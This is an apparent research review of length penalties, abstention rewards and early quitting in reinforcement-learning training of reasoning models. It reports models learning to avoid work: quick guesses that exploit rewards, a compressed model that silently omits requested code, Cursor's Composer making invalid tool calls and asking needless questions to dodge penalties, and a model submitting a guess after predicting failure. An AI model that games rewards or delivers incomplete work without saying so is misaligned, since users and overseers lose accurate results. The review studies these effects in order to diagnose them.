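Adjusting the abstention reward before group normalization can also weaken the training signal from rare successes. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions, which raised the group's mean reward and so lowered the advantage of correct answers. Accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. Adjusting the advantages of abstentions after normalization avoided this.

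BET's penalty for premature abstention also doesn't cover quick guesses. On the earlier hard problem, a full attempt uses 12,000 tokens, and a 100-token guess is right 2% of the time. Under BET, the guess earns about 0.02 on average. A full attempt earns about 0.20 if it succeeds 30% of the time, but −0.03 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Guessing earns more when a full attempt's success rate is below about 14%. The forecast penalties don't prevent this, because they depend on the model's predicted token count, not its actual one.

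### How abandoned problems drop out of training

Once every rollout in a group abstains, training can't detect that the problem has become solvable. Abstention is still rewarded because no rollout in the group succeeds, and because all the rewards are identical, every rollout's advantage is zero.

BET prevents this by forcing one attempt. If all 16 rollouts abstain, the software picks one at random and makes it attempt a full solution. The forced decision is left out of the training update, but the reasoning that follows is included. If the attempt succeeds, the other 15 abstentions each receive a reward of −0.8.

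If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16. The model also rarely gets another chance at the same problem, because training used 19,200 problems (300 steps of 64) from a pool of 20,000. Training therefore has to correct a mistaken abstention mostly through successes on similar problems.

Giving up can also spread from hopeless problems to easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy trivia questions, which it usually answered correctly, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong, and let it abstain. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

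Recovery was difficult because the update to the model's choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. When p is close to zero, the update almost vanishes. The term meant to keep the model close to its earlier version shrinks by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model stayed in this state for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering. Che and colleagues also prove that discarding groups in which every rollout abstains doesn't repair the collapse.

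BET's abstention rate leveled off instead. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe happens only if answering every question loses reward on average, and BET's rewards probably don't meet that condition. The penalty for a wrong answer is at most 0.2, and about 65% of the initial attempts at the training problems were right.

Their own solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions in its test group and got 94% right. The model can learn from an attempt at every question, but on long reasoning problems, training would also spend compute on hopeless ones.

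*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a related problem in models that search for information: they drift toward refusing because it takes less work than a search with several steps. Its method bases the reward for abstaining on each question's estimated chance of success, and lowers that reward when the model begins to default to refusing.

A model may also learn the most from the problems it abandons. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, penalizing the failed answers. On difficult test sets, this raised the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, while training on problems it already solved lowered that share. After ordinary training, the model could also solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times.

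In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model took longer to learn a set of programming problems that it initially never solved. Training began with a warm-up that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, then switched to rewarding only full solutions. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it rose. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts contains no success at least 85% of the time, so BET's rule would have rewarded abstention through most of this period.

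Waiting isn't always enough for a model to start solving a hard problem. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* that several training methods made no progress on a graph-search task the model never solved. Adding easier versions to the training set eventually let it solve the hard task. *POPE* (2026) found that standard ways of encouraging exploration made few additional hard math problems solvable. These results suggest that developers should build up a model's abilities before teaching it to abstain, because a model that abstains early can miss a problem it was about to learn to solve.

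### Giving up partway through

With BET, the choice to abstain comes before the reasoning starts, when there is the least information about how an attempt will go. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with Guan and colleagues' paper, instead allows abstention at any token. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on the model's internal states to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be right. Generation stops when this estimate falls below a threshold that represents the value of abstaining, for example by passing the question to an expert.

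This preserves exploration because the small network learns from attempts that ran to the end. The network also scores an unfinished solution by its eventual answer.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule never earns less on average than always finishing. But it can still quit too early. Suppose abstaining earns 0.10, and the next paragraph will show whether an idea works. The idea has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the answer has an 80% chance of being right, and if it doesn't, the answer will be wrong. The current chance of success is therefore 8%, so the rule stops and earns 0.10. Writing one more paragraph and then deciding would earn an average of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17, before any penalty for the extra tokens. Hard problems often have this structure, with a low chance of success until a key step works.

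In the experiments, the rule was better at selecting correct answers than methods that decided at a fixed point. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, got 16% of OlympiadBench problems right without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. But that was only 6.4% of all the problems, so the model also gave up more than half of its correct answers.

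A milder setting on GSM8K had a similar drawback. When the model abstained on 10% of problems, accuracy on the rest rose from 87–88% to 92%, so roughly half of the abandoned attempts would have been right. This tradeoff makes sense only if a wrong answer does real harm or a good fallback is available.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method against BET and found that it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Omni-Math from 54.5% to 41.4%. Their scoring gives no credit for abstention, so it penalizes a method designed to make the remaining answers more reliable.

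### What an explicit abstention gives the user

A short wrong answer and an abstention may use equally few tokens, but the user has to discover that the answer is wrong. Guan and colleagues found that most failures on their number puzzles were plausible derivations with subtle errors, such as using a number twice. An abstention signals the failure, so the user or the surrounding software can try a stronger model, allow more tokens or ask a person.

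Admitting failure can also preserve useful work. Guan and colleagues turned failed attempts into training examples that end with an apology and a summary of the progress made. On one number puzzle, the trained model reported that it had found no expression equal to the target and described the approaches it had tried. Before training, Qwen3-8B presented 65.5% of its failures on these puzzles as answers. After training, it presented 7.0% as answers, and its accuracy rose slightly. On Sudoku, which wasn't part of the training, it still presented 43% of its failures as answers.

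The training method also matters. A version trained only to imitate correct answers and refusals declined 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none, although the original model had solved 47%. An explicit refusal is more honest than a guess, but it is no more useful if the model refuses problems it can solve.

The wording should also make clear that the problem is too hard for the model. BET replaces the answer with the label "Unsolvable", which a user could take to mean that the problem has no solution. The responses in *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) instead state that the question is beyond the model's capability and suggest a possible approach.

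Davidov and colleagues warn that users may come to assume a model always abstains when uncertain. BET still attempted an answer in about one in seven rollouts on problems the original model had never solved, and most of those answers were probably wrong. A user who has seen the model decline other problems may be more inclined to trust those wrong answers.

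## Shortcuts and avoided work in trained models

Math benchmarks mostly measure whether the final answer is right. On other tasks, a model can also save effort by skipping a check, leaving out part of the output, or asking a question instead of acting. Few experiments have tested how length penalties affect this behavior. Some of the clearest cases of avoided work come from training with other incentives, and reports of low effort in deployed models often have causes outside training.

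### A length penalty tested on other tasks

In early 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects of length penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 math problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers, and didn't divide by the standard deviation. The penalized length included both the chain of thought and the final answer. They then tested the model on tasks unlike the training problems.

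One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with a penalty strength of 0.4, it was right in 84%. In about half of the wrong attempts, it checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. This shortcut accounts for most of the increase from six failures to 16.

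The model used the shortcut from the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its approach to the task as well as its wording. When prompted to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had kept the ability but no longer used it by default. A ten-point gap would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but the test used a single text and compared the trained model with the untrained one rather than with one trained without a penalty.

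The other task was to turn a method of a Python class into a standalone function and return the complete code. For this task, the researchers did compare their most compressed model with one trained without a length penalty. The compressed model had trained for another 60 steps at a penalty strength of 0.6. Its accuracy dropped sharply on two of the problems. It wrote the new function correctly, copied the class up to where the old method had been, and often stopped there.

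None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model skipped copying but still did the essential work. This reading is generous because the request was for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the output would lose working methods. Nothing in the chain of thought indicated that the model would leave anything out.

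Other changes were milder. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three models trained with the penalty gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones, but the overall refusal rate barely changed. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge model's ratings showed no clear difference in hallucination, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

One side effect of the length penalty was welcome. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. When models switched to the hinted answer, those trained with a stronger penalty were more likely to state in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. This held even among responses of similar length.

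Training showed no sign of collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. Dai and colleagues, using standard GRPO, saw a collapse with the same reward at half the strength. This contrast fits the view that dividing by the standard deviation makes length penalties dangerous, although the models and other settings also differed.

The AIME check was rough because it used only one attempt at each of 30 problems. That gives a score a standard error of about nine points, so the check would detect a collapse in performance but could miss a smaller loss. The researchers cut output to about 15% of its original length and found it hard to go further without destroying the model's capabilities. All their models were small, and they examined shortcuts in only two kinds of task.

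### Tasks with partial credit

A math answer is usually right or wrong, but the quality of a search query or a piece of writing varies by degree, so a length penalty can more easily favor mediocre work. Suppose one query scores 0.9 for quality after 200 tokens of reasoning, and another scores 0.7 after 10 tokens. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, the better query gets a reward of 0.50 and the worse one gets 0.68.

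The shopping model described in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, which lost its reasoning under a fixed penalty, faced this problem. The proposed repair considers quality first. It compares lengths only if at least two rollouts for the same input pass a quality threshold and differ meaningfully in length. It then sets a budget near the short end of the acceptable rollouts and reduces the reward only for reasoning beyond that budget:

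reward = Q × exp(−λ × excess/budget)

Here Q is the quality score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A rollout within its budget gains nothing by being shorter. The report also rejects exact length targets, because a model could reach the target by repeating itself.

Multiplying can still rank a worse query above a better one. With a budget of 100 tokens and λ at 0.3, the better query in the example would earn 0.9 × exp(−0.3), or about 0.67, just below the other query's 0.70. A separate check weakens the penalty when it would reverse a clear difference in quality, and removes it if weakening isn't enough.

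Like ACOER's budget, this one can keep falling as answers get shorter, until it reaches a set minimum. The method also keeps GRPO's usual division. The quality threshold protects against bad short answers only as well as the evaluator can recognize them.

### Penalties in large-scale training

Two accounts from large developers show that a length penalty needn't make a model give up. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained to maximize correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally produced longer solutions again as its performance rose further.

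The last phase is the most informative because the collapsed models in earlier experiments kept their answers short and lost accuracy. This phase is consistent with the break-even rule, since once a model has learned to reason more efficiently, extra tokens may improve its accuracy enough to offset the length penalty where they previously didn't, provided it still produces some longer attempts.

Meta also reports that single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts both rose steadily on the training problems. If the model had been abandoning many hard problems, the share solved at least once would probably have stalled or fallen, as it did on AIME after DLER's training. But Meta doesn't give the penalty's formula or strength in the announcement, or say whether the penalty applied to wrong answers. The three phases appeared only on a subset of tests, and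 an average can rise even if the model abandons a few problems.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives more detail about its penalty, which follows Xiang and colleagues' design. For a rollout of ℓ tokens, the deduction is

0.25 × p × ℓ/L

where p is the problem's pass rate and L is the maximum length. Microsoft raised L in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so the price of each token fell as training went on. On a problem with a pass rate of 30%, the price was about 0.000009 per token at the first stage and about 0.000001 at 64,000 tokens. If a right answer earns 1, both are well below the break-even price of 0.0000235 in the earlier worked example. At the final stage, Microsoft removed the penalty.

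Microsoft AI's choice of training problems probably matters as much as the formula. The company sampled 128 rollouts per problem and trained only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%, because groups with nearly uniform results provide little training signal. The filter also discards the all-wrong and all-correct groups in which GRPO's division magnifies length differences.

At a pass rate of 10%, a very short failure earns only 0.025 more reward than one that uses the whole allowance, a difference of about 0.08 in advantage. A correct answer has an advantage of about +3. The penalty therefore gives the model little incentive to quit, although problems below the 10% threshold don't train the model at all until it gets better at them.

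The model began this training with no examples of written reasoning and eventually scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Performance dropped suddenly in some runs, but Microsoft AI attributes those drops mainly to small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them. The final score shows that a model trained with a length penalty can still do well on hard math, but it doesn't show how much the penalty helped or hurt. Developers may also be less likely to publish details of failed runs.

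### When one action escapes the penalty

Cursor's coding model Composer learned to avoid difficult work in ways unrelated to token penalties. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training it on live use. Cursor gives users the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. A full cycle takes about five hours.

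Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a negative reward.

Discarded examples can't directly reinforce anything, so the habit probably developed indirectly. When Composer made a valid attempt at a hard task and failed, training made that kind of attempt less likely. Other actions had to become more likely as a result, and training never discouraged broken calls.

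Training on live requests may make this worse, because each request normally gets one response instead of a group. If training compares that response with responses to other requests, a failure on a hard task looks bad even if no attempt would have succeeded.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. The fix was simple because a broken tool call is never useful.

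The second case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0, an edit with a 30% chance of being good averages −0.40. Asking scores higher on average whenever that chance is below 50%.

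Cursor couldn't simply punish all questions, because requests can be ambiguous and a question is sometimes the right response. But Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to hold back never reversed, and that the editing rate would have fallen sharply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, in a way they don't describe, until the rate stabilized.

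Che and colleagues' model could avoid work by abstaining, much as a model under a fixed per-token penalty can by guessing quickly. The Composer cases show how readily models can learn such shortcuts in training, but not how often length penalties create them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because users notice when it fails to do its job. This is true only if users' reactions affect the reward. While Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, users' annoyance at those calls couldn't discourage the model from making more of them.

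### Low effort in deployed models

Users see only a model's behavior, so a change in the product can look like a change in the model. In spring 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, explained the complaints by pointing to two changes. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason instead of using a fixed budget. In March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium.

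Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation |

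None of the three was a penalty in training, and Anthropic says the problems didn't affect customers who used the models directly through its API. The effort setting is still an example of the same tradeoff. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users who gave it harder work may have noticed a larger drop in capability.

The instruction in the third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. So an instruction to be brief can lower performance without any retraining, and a narrow set of tests can miss the drop.

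Anthropic lists model training among the tools it used to make Opus 4.7 less verbose, but it doesn't describe the method or connect that training to the complaints.

Effort settings also make it harder to judge a model by a single result. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six settings for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's system card for these models reports performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, which helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that was running at low effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the earlier GPT-5.5 as checking its work and continuing until the task is done, but doesn't show which rewards produced this behavior.

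### Whether models think less as problems get harder

Some tests find that models don't increase their effort on harder problems. *MentisOculi* (2026) gave people and models visual puzzles at five levels of difficulty. People spent more time on the harder levels and still solved more than 60% of the puzzles at the hardest level. Google's Gemini 3 used no more tokens at level 5 than at level 3, and it performed about as well as people given between five and ten seconds.

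Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, found that some models even used fewer tokens. Their benchmark contains 113 math problems, most of which humans haven't solved. Level 0 problems have known solutions, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. The table shows average tokens on failed attempts.

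| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |

The three models whose reasoning the researchers could read also changed strategy more often on harder problems. GLM 5.1 switched 1.04 times per 1,000 tokens at level 0 and 3.00 times at level 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give up on each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it was going to fail and then submitted a guess. Some of its reasoning also seemed to reflect time pressure, although the prompt set no time limit.

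The decline is smaller than it looks from the first column. There are only ten level 0 problems, and Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each solved three, so each of their level 0 averages covers only seven failures. Even at level 3, most models wrote more than 50,000 tokens before failing. Stopping may also be sensible on a problem that no one has solved.

None of these findings links the behavior to a length penalty. The benchmarks test finished models, so they can't separate the effect of one training reward from everything else that shaped a model. Remarks about time pressure could come from training with a length limit or penalty, or from imitating people who write that way. A direct test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the penalty and one without, as the refactoring experiment did.

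By contrast, in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), eight models solved spatial puzzles one step at a time, and all tended to use more tokens as difficulty rose. The extra tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy. When the models could retrace their steps, they used the most tokens but tended to head for shorter, simpler paths, which made the stronger models less accurate. A model can therefore take a shortcut in its solution while writing more.

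*TopoBench* (2026) examined when DeepSeek V3.2 explicitly gave up on topological puzzles. In 900 attempts, the model never gave up before it had written 22,305 tokens. The attempts in which it gave up were on average 23% longer than other failures and clustered near the token limit. Harder puzzles led the model to write more and to give up more often, so length alone doesn't explain why it gave up. But it had clearly not learned to avoid these puzzles from the start.
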